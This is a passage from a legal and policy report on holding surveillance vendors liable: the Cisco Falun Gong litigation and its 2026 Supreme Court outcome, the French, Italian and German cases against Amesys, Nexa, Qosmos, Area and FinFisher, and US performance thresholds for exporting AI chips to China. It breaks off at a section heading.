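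The plaintiffs relied heavily on Cisco's sales material to show what the company knew. They said its brochures and presentations offered help with the *douzheng* of Falun Gong. The word literally means "struggle", and the plaintiffs said the Party used it for campaigns of persecution and torture. They also cited seven shareholder resolutions between 2002 and 2010 that raised human-rights concerns. A trial would have had to settle what Cisco's staff understood by *douzheng*.

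Cisco said that it sold standard equipment and did not tailor it for repression. In its 2011 *Defendants’ Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss*, the company also argued that it had fully complied with US policy on trade with China and that its products were not primarily useful for interception.

### Two statutes and two standards

The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over torts (wrongs for which the victim can claim damages) "committed in violation of the law of nations" or a US treaty. Congress passed it after attacks on foreign diplomats in the United States caused diplomatic trouble. Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed foreign plaintiffs to sue a foreign official over torture.

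The Alien Tort Statute lets courts hear a case but does not say which wrongs people may sue over. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said that judges could recognise a few new causes of action, or rights to sue over particular wrongs, if two conditions held. The international rule at issue had to be about as definite and widely accepted as the three that people could sue over in 1789, which concerned safe conducts, ambassadors and piracy. It also had to be prudent for judges to act without Congress.

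Later decisions ruled out suits over conduct abroad (2013), suits against foreign companies (2018) and suits based only on general decisions at an American headquarters (2021). Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* pointed out that these decisions did not rule out a claim that an American company's engineers had done the work in California.

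The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does create a cause of action against an individual, though not a company, who "subjects" someone to torture. Charles Lee, a US citizen among the plaintiffs, sued Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, and Fredy Cheung, a vice-president of Cisco China, under the Act.

The plaintiffs accused Cisco of aiding and abetting torture, not of committing it. Aiding and abetting means helping someone else commit a wrong, with help that has a substantial effect on the wrong and with a guilty state of mind. American courts disagreed about what that state of mind must be. Under a knowledge standard, it is enough for the helper to know that the assistance will contribute to the abuse, or to be aware of a substantial likelihood that it will. Under a purpose standard, the helper must act in order to bring the abuse about.

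The difference matters most for a vendor that knows what the police will do and cares only about being paid. In these invented examples, the police torture the people they find and the equipment helps them substantially.

| What the vendor did | Knowledge standard | Purpose standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sold standard routers to a phone company, with no sign that the police would misuse them | Not liable | Not liable |
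| Sold a standard deep packet inspection (DPI) system to police who it knew would torture the people they found | Liable | Probably not liable |
| Wrote software to find members of a banned religion and advertised it as help in persecuting them | Liable | Probably liable |

The knowledge standard goes back to the trials after the Second World War. A British tribunal convicted the owner of a chemical company who had sold Zyklon B to the SS knowing that it would be used to kill people. An American tribunal acquitted other defendants in a case about the same gas because the evidence did not show that they knew this. Two federal appeals courts nevertheless preferred the purpose standard, which they took from the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Cisco plaintiffs prepared for either standard by alleging intent as well as knowledge, as *Cisco Accused of Helping China Track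 Dissidents* (Opinio Juris, 2011) observed.

### Customisation in the lower courts

In September 2014, in *Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Davila accepted that the plaintiffs had properly alleged customisation but did not think it was enough. He reasoned that the product, "even as specifically customized", could serve many crime-control purposes without torture. In his view, Cisco might have known that the police would arrest Falun Gong followers without knowing that they would torture them. He also found the connection between Cisco's work in California and the abuses in China too weak.

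A parallel suit in Maryland involved less customisation. Three jailed Chinese writers filed it in June 2011, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cisco Systems lawsuits (re China)*. A court filing in *Doe I et al v. Cisco Systems, Inc. et al* describes their claim as concerning sales of routers and related hardware and services. A judge dismissed it in February 2014, partly because the writers had not plausibly alleged either the required assistance or the required state of mind. The suit accusing Cisco of customising its product was also dismissed that year.

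The appeal in the California case lasted until July 2023, partly because the judges waited for two Supreme Court decisions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then voted two to one to revive the claims against Cisco and voted unanimously to revive Lee's claim against the executives.

Writing for the majority, Berzon rejected the argument that the technology's lawful uses protected Cisco from liability. She relied on the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had supplied rebels in Sierra Leone with weapons and satellite phones. The court in that case had said that even innocuous goods could assist a crime, depending on their effect in practice. The Golden Shield also helped with legitimate police work, but Berzon did not think this made Cisco's alleged help with persecution less substantial. China's inability to build the system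 alone at the time also counted against Cisco.

She adopted the knowledge standard and found that the sales material, the shareholders' warnings and years of public reporting on torture satisfied it at this stage. She added in a footnote that the allegations would probably meet the purpose standard too, because Cisco had allegedly tailored its products to the persecution in order to win the contracts.

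On the allegations, Berzon had the better argument about knowledge. It is hard to write software for finding the members of a group without learning why the customer wants to find them. But she did not make customisation a requirement for liability. The sellers of Zyklon B had supplied a delousing agent that could lawfully have been sold to another buyer. In Cisco's case, customisation was evidence that the company's help was substantial and that it knew what the help was for.

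A customisation test of responsibility has the advantage of concerning the vendor's own acts, which leave traces in contracts, code and training manuals. But it would miss a vendor that sells a fully configurable DPI device and lets the buyer write the rules. If courts looked only for customisation, vendors would have a good reason to avoid working on their customers' rule files. A knowledge standard could cover such a vendor, but it would make liability somewhat less predictable. Berzon noted that courts may infer knowledge when abuses are widely known, so a company selling ordinary equipment to a notorious police force could not be sure of avoiding liability.

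Even the 2023 ruling would have been of little use in a lawsuit over censorship alone. The plaintiffs sued over torture, killings and other grave abuses, and the right to read a blocked newspaper would probably not have met the test in *Sosa*.

Cisco also argued that it was entitled to rely on US export controls, which did not cover networking products. The controls required licences for police equipment such as batons and shields, and after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended licences for exports of crime-control equipment to China. Berzon rejected Cisco's argument, holding that a decision not to restrict networking exports in general did not protect a company from liability if it used a particular sale to assist torture.

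Judge Christen dissented on the Alien Tort Statute claims, reasoning that a court could not hold Cisco liable without finding that China's ruling party and police had violated international law. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Patrick Bumatay, writing for six dissenters, objected that the statute had become a weapon against foreign nations, the Daily Journal reported.

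### The Supreme Court's decision of 23 June 2026

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that courts may not create new causes of action under the Alien Tort Statute. It also held, by eight to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion on the first point rests on the separation of powers. Congress decides who may sue and for what, and the Constitution expressly gives it the power to define offences against the law of nations. Suits under the statute also affect foreign policy, even when the defendant is American, because judges generally must examine what a foreign government did.

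In *Sosa*, the Court had treated these concerns as reasons for caution. Barrett wrote that under more recent decisions, a single sound reason to think that Congress might not want a new right to sue is enough to stop a court from creating one, and that there would always be such a reason in this area. Congress had also already provided a remedy in the 1991 act. The class of suits that *Sosa* had left open was therefore a "null set". Since the plaintiffs had no right to sue over the abuses themselves, they also could not sue over assistance with them.

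Barrett reasoned that to "subject" people to torture under the 1991 act is to cause them to undergo it, whereas a helper may be several steps removed from the torture. Congress mentions aiding and abetting when it wants to include it, and it did not do so in this act.

The ruling therefore does not decide whether customisation makes a vendor responsible, or whether knowledge is enough. It also does not clear Cisco of the allegations.

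Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson on the Alien Tort Statute, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She asked why judges could hear suits over the three historic wrongs but not over torture or genocide, when the statute mentions none of them. She also doubted that the suits were out of control. According to a study she cited, people had filed only 300 by 2022, and 52 had succeeded.

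Sotomayor thought this case posed little diplomatic risk because Congress and the executive had both condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China, which had objected to an earlier suit against its own officials, filed nothing in this one. Her reasoning is a good answer to the claim that every such suit endangers foreign relations, but it is less persuasive about what the executive wanted. In 2023 Berzon had pointed to the US government's silence, but by 2026 the government was supporting Cisco before the Supreme Court.

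Only Sotomayor would have allowed Lee's claim. She argued that a company that equips a torture chamber also subjects the victims to torture. Kagan and Jackson agreed with the majority's result on this point, though not with all its reasoning.

### What remains open

The decision bars suits against vendors and also stops foreigners from using the Alien Tort Statute to sue the torturers themselves, although the 1991 act still allows some claims against torturers.

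| Route | Position after the ruling | Obstacle in a case like Cisco's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alien Tort Statute | Open only for the three historic wrongs | Surveillance is none of them |
| Torture Victim Protection Act | Open against individuals who torture or order torture | A vendor's staff will rarely have done either |
| State law | Not decided | The injury happened abroad, perhaps long ago |
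| Foreign courts | Not affected | The court needs authority over the vendor or its staff |
| Export-control penalties | Not affected | A rule must have covered the sale |
| A new federal law | Up to Congress | Congress has to pass it |

The plaintiffs had also sued under California law for battery, assault, false imprisonment and unfair business practices. Davila did not decide these claims after he dismissed the federal ones. Cisco had argued in 2011 that they were filed too late and that California tort law does not apply to injuries in China. Future plaintiffs could avoid the first objection by suing sooner, but the second could still defeat their claims. For the existing plaintiffs, the Supreme Court's ruling "effectively ends" the litigation, according to *Complete Supreme Court victory for Cisco in landmark Alien Tort Statute case*, an account by Cisco's law firm, Davis Polk.

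Another federal law makes it a crime to manufacture or sell devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secret interception. This resembles the European Union's test of whether a product was specially designed for covert surveillance. The plaintiffs also brought a claim under this law, but Davila dismissed it because he accepted that Cisco had built the system in the normal course of its business, which the law exempts. They did not pursue the claim on appeal. Prosecutors can still enforce the law, but the exception could also protect other network vendors.

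French judges have criminally investigated surveillance vendors for complicity in torture. American export-control penalties are also still available, but only if a rule already restricted the sale. The Commerce Department could fine Computerlinks over the filters in Syria because the embargo covered them. If Cisco was right that networking products for the Chinese police needed no licence, selling them broke no export rule, whatever the company knew.

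Congress could restore liability by adding aiding and abetting to the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. It did something similar for terrorism in 2016, when it let victims sue those who knowingly give substantial help to attacks by designated groups. Congress could also specify whether liability requires purpose or only knowledge, and whether selling a standard product is enough.

### Liability after the sale and control before it

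Business groups welcomed the decision. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Cisco Systems v. Doe I* (2026) said that it had stopped activists from seeking "massive liability" for abuses that third parties committed overseas. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had filed briefs urging this result, according to its *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* page. Both groups can fairly say that Cisco spent fifteen years defending itself without any court finding that it had done wrong. Barrett also noted that many defendants in such suits had paid large settlements, and that the ruling gives companies clarity.

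The human-rights group PJI (2026) objected that the ruling's effects go far beyond Cisco because the justices had in effect overruled *Sosa*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had welcomed the 2023 decision, calling the Alien Tort Statute an important way to hold companies accountable if they "choose profit over human lives".

The practical loss is easy to overstate, because successful suits were rare and this one never compensated anyone. Nobody knows how many sales the threat of a suit prevented. But victims could sue without persuading an official to act, whereas the Entity List depends on officials, who were slow to list Sandvine. Plaintiffs whose suit survived a motion to dismiss could also have demanded the vendor's internal files. In Syria and Pakistan, much of the comparable evidence came from activists and leaks.

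Cisco's argument that it could rely on gaps in the export rules failed in 2023, but the Supreme Court has since given American vendors much the same protection on other grounds. Unless Congress acts or state courts agree to hear these cases, a vendor that writes software for tracking a religious minority faces little risk of liability to victims in American courts. The main American restraint on such sales is now any export rules in force at the time of sale.

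## Amesys, Qosmos, Area and FinFisher: criminal cases in Europe

In Europe, surveillance vendors have mostly faced criminal investigations instead of damages claims like the one against Cisco. French judges have investigated complicity in torture, which depends on what happened to people after the sale. Italian and German prosecutors have investigated exports without a licence, and those cases depend on what the law required at the time of export. By late 2026, none of the four companies below or their managers was known to have been convicted.

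### Amesys in Libya

In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with Eagle, an interception system that used deep packet inspection (DPI). FIDH's *L’affaire Amesys* (2016) says Eagle could collect a whole country's communications and pick out groups of people by criteria its user chose.

The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and a French partner group filed a criminal complaint alleging complicity in torture on 19 October 2011, two months after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the sale. The torturers and victims were Libyan, but under the UN Convention against Torture, French courts can try torture committed abroad if the suspect is in France, and Amesys had its head office there.

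Under the French penal code, an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit a crime. A court would therefore need proof that Libyan officers tortured particular people, that Eagle helped them do it, and that Amesys knew it was helping. It probably would not need proof that Amesys wanted anyone tortured. In a 2021 case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, France's highest court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need only know about the crimes. That reasoning seems to apply to torture too, and it resembles the knowledge standard that an American appeals court applied to Cisco in 2023.

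In March 2012 the Paris prosecutor's office tried to stop the case at the start, arguing that selling equipment to a state could not in itself be part of a crime. An investigating judge replied that an investigation was meant to find out whether the facts amounted to a crime, and an appeal court agreed in January 2013. The prosecutors had a point about sales in general, but the complaint alleged that Amesys knew what this particular customer would do. The case would have ended within six months if French law did not let victims and some associations take a complaint to an investigating judge themselves.

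Five Libyans testified in mid-2013. One was a student whom security officers had summoned in Tripoli on 16 February 2011. They played her recordings of her Skype conversations, showed her printouts of her private Yahoo and Facebook messages, asked who the usernames belonged to, and tortured her. A civil servant from Misrata said officers tortured him for three days until he gave them his email passwords, though he believed they already had the information. A sixth witness described his arrest and torture in late 2009, which suggests that Eagle was in use well before the uprising. The judge also obtained files from Libya's internal security service that showed officers tracking activists by their email addresses.

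This is strong evidence that the officers who tortured these people had intercepted their messages, but weaker evidence that they used Eagle to do it. Skype encrypted its calls, so a system that only copied passing traffic probably could not have recorded them. The officers may also have had spyware or a seized computer. The judges have since appointed a technical expert.

To show knowledge, the complainants point out that Amesys dealt with Abdullah al-Senussi, the head of Libyan intelligence, whom a Paris court had already sentenced to life in prison for terrorism. The regime's record was also well known, and France's junior minister for human rights objected in the press when Gaddafi visited Paris in December 2007. Amesys's defence, in a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, is that it made the deal when France and the West were reaching out to Libya. That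 may explain why the company thought the sale was acceptable, but it does not show that it was unaware of what Senussi's service did.

TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* covers the later history. In May 2017 the judges made Amesys an "assisted witness", a French status for someone whom the evidence implicates, but not strongly enough for charges. They charged the company, two executives and two employees in mid-2021. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against the company and the executives and cancelled those against the employees. The defence and the prosecutor then both asked for more investigation. The judges refused, but the appeal court ordered some of it. In April 2025 TRIAL International still listed the case as indicted, with no trial. Fifteen years after the complaint, none seems to have begun.

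### Nexa in Egypt

Former Amesys executives later managed Nexa Technologies, which sold a system called Cerebro to Egypt. FIDH and its partners asked for an investigation in November 2017, and judges charged Nexa and four executives with complicity in torture in 2021. VOA's *Spyware Charges Against French Company Dropped* reports that the Paris appeal court cancelled the charges in December 2022 but did not close the case. No new charges seem to have followed.

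Nexa Technologies (2024) denied that Cerebro was spyware. It said the product showed only which internet address had connected to which server, not the contents of messages, and that the customer had removed it around 2019. The sale had gone through French export control and "was not denied", which could mean that officials approved it or that they thought it needed no licence. The company says the court dropped the charges for these reasons. If Cerebro collected only metadata, a link to torture would be harder to prove but still possible, because the police can find the readers of a banned website without opening their messages.

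### The unfinished system in Syria

Area and Qosmos both worked on a project called Asfador. IrpiMedia's *Surveillance tech and export licenses* (2023) reports that Area, the main contractor, signed an agreement with the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment in March 2010, the day before Italy's president arrived in Syria for an official visit. Area planned an interception centre with probes that would monitor internet traffic and archive emails, and used products from Qosmos in France and Utimaco in Germany. It exported equipment from February to November 2011, then withdrew, leaving the system unfinished. The EU's embargo on monitoring equipment for Syria began two months later.

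FIDH and its French partner accused Qosmos of complicity in torture in July 2012. The company denied the accusation, said it had never had a contract with the Syrian government, and filed its own complaint against the groups. A full judicial investigation opened only in April 2014, as FIDH's *France* (2014) announced. A year later the judge made Qosmos an assisted witness but never charged it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Qosmos lawsuit (re Syria)*, the judge dismissed the case on 31 December 2020 because there was too little evidence of a causal link between the equipment, which the summary calls defective, and the regime's torture.

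The dismissal leaves open whether a component maker can be an accomplice, because the judge would have faced the same gap in the evidence if Qosmos had built the entire system. Still, complicity is harder to prove against a company that supplied only a part. The supplier may have contracted with another company, so it can plausibly say it knew little about the final user, and its part does nothing until somebody builds the rest.

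How much this excuses a supplier depends on the part it supplied. Unlike the ordinary servers in Pakistan's firewall, a DPI probe lets a monitoring centre sort traffic by person and topic, and engineers who install one will probably learn what the centre is for. It seems more sensible to judge a supplier by what its part contributed to the surveillance and what it knew about the whole system than by whether it signed the contract with the government.

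How Qosmos fared also depended partly on luck. If Area had finished the system and the Syrian police had used it to find people to torture, Qosmos would have been in much more legal trouble for the same conduct.

### Area's two cases

In late 2012, Italian prosecutors pursued Area on an accusation of financing terrorism. They found no clear evidence of this and reduced the accusation to a breach of export rules. In 2018 they asked for the case to end, and it did.

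By then, prosecutors had no realistic chance of proving even the lesser offence. The economic development ministry had authorised the export and, according to the dismissal, internet surveillance systems were added to the dual-use list only at the start of 2015. Andrea Formenti, Area's chief executive at the time, told prosecutors that the company had asked for permission because this was one of its first foreign projects. They found his account "more than credible". They never identified "Firas", a man whom former employees had linked to Syrian intelligence and who might have led them to the real user. But because the export was authorised and the systems were not yet listed, proof that Firas was a spy would probably have changed the result only if Area had lied about the user in its application.

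The American case was far simpler. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Italian Company Agrees to $100,000 Penalty for Unlawful Technology Export to Syria* (2014), Area's monitoring system contained too little American content for US rules to cover it. But on 3 September 2011, an Area technician flew to Syria with $139,694 worth of American equipment for testing the system. He installed it and trained the customer's staff. Area needed a licence for this under the US embargo and did not have one.

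The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Area S.p.A* (2014) contains a single charge, acting with knowledge of a violation. The evidence of knowledge was routine paperwork, including a 2010 notice in which an American manufacturer told Area that its computers were subject to US rules on embargoed countries and gave the address of the Commerce Department's website. The maker of the test equipment had sent a similar notice. Area settled for $100,000 in September 2014, three years after the flight, without admitting or denying the charge.

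The penalty was civil rather than criminal and came to about 70 percent of the value of the goods, whereas the distributor of Blue Coat's filters had to pay twice the filters' value. It is the only known penalty over Asfador, and Area incurred it for the test instruments, not for a system meant to collect Syrians' emails.

### FinFisher in Turkey

FinFisher, a Munich company, made FinSpy, spyware that governments use to monitor phones and computers. EU controls on tools for such software took effect on 31 December 2014. German prosecutors say that FinFisher signed a €5.04 million contract with Turkey's National Intelligence Organisation in January 2015. According to an account republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, FinFisher had no German export approval, and its managers concealed the deal by sending the technology through a company they had set up in Bulgaria. Duane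 Morris' *Germany* (2023), a law firm's note, adds that the managers allegedly falsified export documents to hide the destination.

In 2017 FinSpy appeared on a fake website aimed at the Turkish opposition, according to AP's *German prosecutors charge four over violating trade act to sell spyware* (2023). In response, four German rights groups and media organisations filed a complaint in July 2019. Prosecutors have to prove that the managers intentionally exported listed software outside the EU without a licence, and a court could convict them without hearing from any victims. The website alone would not prove such an export, because a copy of the software could have left Germany before the controls began. Contracts, invoices and shipping papers are better evidence. Investigators searched 15 properties and worked with authorities in five other countries.

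FinFisher denied that it had supplied Turkey or broken export rules. Prosecutors charged four former managing directors on 3 May 2023, according to *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023) by ECCHR, one of the groups that had complained. DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* describes the charge as a "commercial" breach of Germany's foreign trade law. *Predatorgate* (2026), by the European digital-rights network EDRi, says that FinFisher's shutdown has brought no criminal convictions of executives. No verdict has been reported since.

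### Complicity and licence offences compared

| Case | Offence | Must prosecutors link the product to a victim? | Latest known position | Time from complaint, start or act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amesys (Libya) | Complicity in torture | Yes | Company and two executives charged, no trial | 15 years so far |
| Nexa (Egypt) | Complicity in torture | Yes | Charges cancelled, investigation left open | 9 years so far |
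| Qosmos (Syria) | Complicity in torture | Yes | Dismissed in 2020 | 8 years |
| Area, in Italy | Breach of export rules | No | Dismissed in 2018 | 5 years |
| Area, in the United States | Unlicensed transfer of American goods | No | Settled in 2014 | 3 years |
| FinFisher (Turkey) | Unlicensed export | No | Four managers charged, no known verdict | 7 years so far |

The licence cases moved faster mainly because the evidence was in the exporter's own country. Prosecutors can use a German ministry's files to show that a licence was missing, and records from the exporter's office to show that a destination was false. To prove complicity, they have to connect a product to what happened in interrogations abroad. In the Amesys case, investigators could use Libyan security files because Gaddafi's government had fallen. Investigators in the Nexa case cannot expect the same access from the present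 Egyptian government. Syria's files may have become easier to reach when Assad fell, but the Qosmos investigation had ended four years earlier.

But prosecutors could have made little use of a licence offence against Amesys, which signed its contract in 2007. The Wassenaar Arrangement did not begin to list this kind of surveillance technology until 2012, as Bromley records. FinFisher's managers face charges over a contract signed a few weeks after the EU controls took effect. The same sale a year earlier might well have been legal, though the consequences for Turkish dissidents would have been the same.

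Official approval also generally rules out a licence offence, as it did for Area in Italy. That is fair to a company that asked and received an answer, although it means nobody is held responsible for the officials' mistake. Approval does not make it lawful to help torturers, so a complicity charge remains possible in principle. In practice, managers can argue that they could hardly be expected to see a problem with the customer when their own government saw none.

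Formenti, who seems to have benefited from the gap in the list, told IrpiMedia that he wanted a carefully classified and regularly updated list of technologies. He complained that the systems that copy a phone company's traffic need no export licence, while the monitoring systems that receive the copies do. Neither kind of offence provides a check on whether buyers keep to the terms of a licence. Formenti proposed that independent inspectors, like election observers, do this.

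Both offences also leave out most censorship, since blocking a newspaper is not torture and seldom requires listed equipment.

In February 2026 a Greek court convicted the founder of Intellexa, the maker of Predator spyware, along with two other senior company figures and a Greek businessman, of illegally accessing data and breaching the confidentiality of communications. EDRi calls this the first criminal conviction of spyware executives in the EU. The sentences add up to more than 126 years, though each defendant would serve at most eight, and the court suspended them pending appeal. Prosecutors did not need a torture victim or a control list because they had victims who were spied on in Greece, where the spying was a crime. Libyan courts under Gaddafi would have been very unlikely to convict anyone of helping his intelligence service read emails.

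### What the companies did during the cases

The Amesys case is the clearest evidence against deterrence. FIDH cites a report by the magazine *Télérama* that the company changed its name and shareholders to sell to Egypt's new government. The Libyan investigation was already under way, but it evidently did not stop people from the same company selling monitoring equipment to another repressive government. However, judges had not yet charged anyone, and if Nexa's account is right, French export officials had allowed the sale. A manager could reasonably have given more weight to the officials' decision than to a slow investigation.

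Area left Syria before any prosecutor was involved. In the month it withdrew, Italy's Pirate Party and a Syrian opposition coalition publicly accused it of helping Assad (VareseNews, *“Spiano i dissidenti siriani”. Protesta del Partito Pirata contro la Area Spa*, 2011), and the repression in Syria was getting worse. Either the accusations or the worsening repression could explain the decision to leave.

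In 2017, after Area had paid its American penalty and while the Italian case was still open, an undercover Al Jazeera film linked the company to a deal, through a partner in Turkey, for South Sudan, which was under embargo. Formenti said that a salesman had acted on his own and that the company would have stopped the deal. Area received no notice of any offence. It stayed in business, and MalpensaNews' *Intelligenza artificiale, deterrenza, cybersorveglianza* (2026) reports a talk by the company's managing director on Europe's dependence on Chinese and American technology.

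Journalists or activists had caught these companies, so their behaviour is weak evidence about vendors that looked at the same cases and quietly turned a customer down, and nobody has counted those refusals.

FinFisher went out of business without a conviction. Prosecutors had its offices searched in October 2020 and seized its accounts. ECCHR says that the company then had to stop trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022, more than a year before anyone was charged. Other vendors may well fear frozen bank accounts more than a trial ten years away. If the allegations are true, though, FinFisher's managers took the licence rule seriously enough in 2015 to forge papers, but it did not deter them from selling the spyware.

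## AI chips: performance thresholds and checks on who uses them

AI chips are processors that do very large numbers of multiplications at once, and companies link thousands of them to train and run AI models. The more calculations a chip can do each second, the more useful it is for this work, and engineers can measure that rate. This makes AI chips easier to define on a control list than network filters, because nobody has found a technical feature that separates a censor's filter from a phone company's.

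The United States began controlling exports of AI chips based on their performance on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips and computers containing them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS said the rule was meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

### The 2022 limits and one chip worked through them

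Under the 2022 rule, a chip bound for China needed a licence if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-rate condition mattered because a large model is spread over many chips, which constantly send each other results during training.

BIS later named the first measure total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

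MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because this counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses less precise numbers.

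Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP there is the same. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it only just met both conditions, and BIS had evidently set the limits to cover this chip.

### Chips made to fit under the limits

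Within about a month Nvidia announced the A800, which had the A100's processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later reduced the data exchange rate of the much faster H100 too, and sold the result in China as the H800. Selling both chips there was legal. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS dropped the data-exchange condition in October 2023. From then on, a chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its "performance density" was at least 5.92. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres (for the A100, 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0). Without this second test, a designer could have made small chips that each scored under 4,800, and a buyer could have combined them.

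The same revision required exporters to notify BIS about certain chips just below the limits and exempted some consumer chips, according to the trade-law note *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Data exchange (GB per second) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
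| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. The notification band began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it met neither condition.

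The H20 was also a better chip than its score suggests. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model from memory again for each piece. Memory speed therefore often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a model, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. BIS had based the score on the needs of training, which left out much of what matters for running a model. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) partly corrected this by adding high-bandwidth memory to the control list.

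The limits also covered some products they were not meant to cover. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scored above 4,800, so the company made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

### Letters to chip makers

BIS can act faster with an "is informed" letter than with a new rule. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the first limits, it told Nvidia that exports of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia needed licences, and it sent AMD a similar notice. Another letter, in October 2023, applied the revised limits to Nvidia's main chips about three weeks ahead of schedule. In November 2024 BIS reportedly told TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to stop supplying certain AI chips to Chinese customers. Investigators had found a TSMC-made part in an AI processor from Huawei, which is on the Entity List.

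In April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia a letter that began requiring licences for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The letter worked like a new entry on the control list, but nobody outside the government could comment on it first. The government reversed itself in July and told Nvidia it would grant the licences.

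### Why a threshold works better here

Computing power is harder to get than traffic filtering. Few companies can design a leading AI chip, and fewer can make one. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, whereas the Syrian authorities filtered much of the country's web traffic with a handful of Blue Coat's appliances. Operators can also repurpose a DPI device by editing a file, but they cannot turn an H20 into an H100 that way.

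But the threshold doesn't separate harmful uses from harmless ones any better than a DPI threshold would. The same H100 can train a model that helps to design weapons or one that recommends shoes. The control works, so far as it does, because the US government wanted to slow advanced AI in China generally and was willing to block many harmless uses to do it. Governments worried about censorship had a narrower aim, because they wanted Egyptian phone companies to be able to keep using DPI to manage congestion.

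Scarcity does not stop smuggling either. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is around a million H100s.

### Rules about supercomputers, owners and training

The October 2022 rule already included an end-use control, which also required a licence for less advanced chips and computers if the exporter knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could do at least 100 quadrillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. Because the end use itself had a measurable threshold, the control was much easier to apply than one based on "internal repression".

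From 17 November 2023, a company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, also needed a licence to receive the listed chips anywhere in the world. A Chinese company could therefore no longer have its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* describes this rule as an end-user control, and BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance issued in May that it still applied.

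In May 2025 BIS warned that an exporter may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will use its chips to train AI models for Chinese parties, and that the models are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This policy distinguishes weapons models from ordinary commercial ones, but few exporters will know what their customer's customer plans to do with a model that does not exist yet.

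### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and limits on the quantities that most other countries could receive.

The interim final rule also added some AI models to the control list. The new entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private.

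The developer can count those operations, so this was another technical threshold. It is weaker than TPP because it measures the computation used to build a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. An exporter can also send the model file abroad in hours without a physical shipment.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so it was not enforcing any list entry for model weights when the government issued its licence order on Anthropic's models in June 2026. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, deleting 4E091, the entry for model weights.

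### What China can buy now

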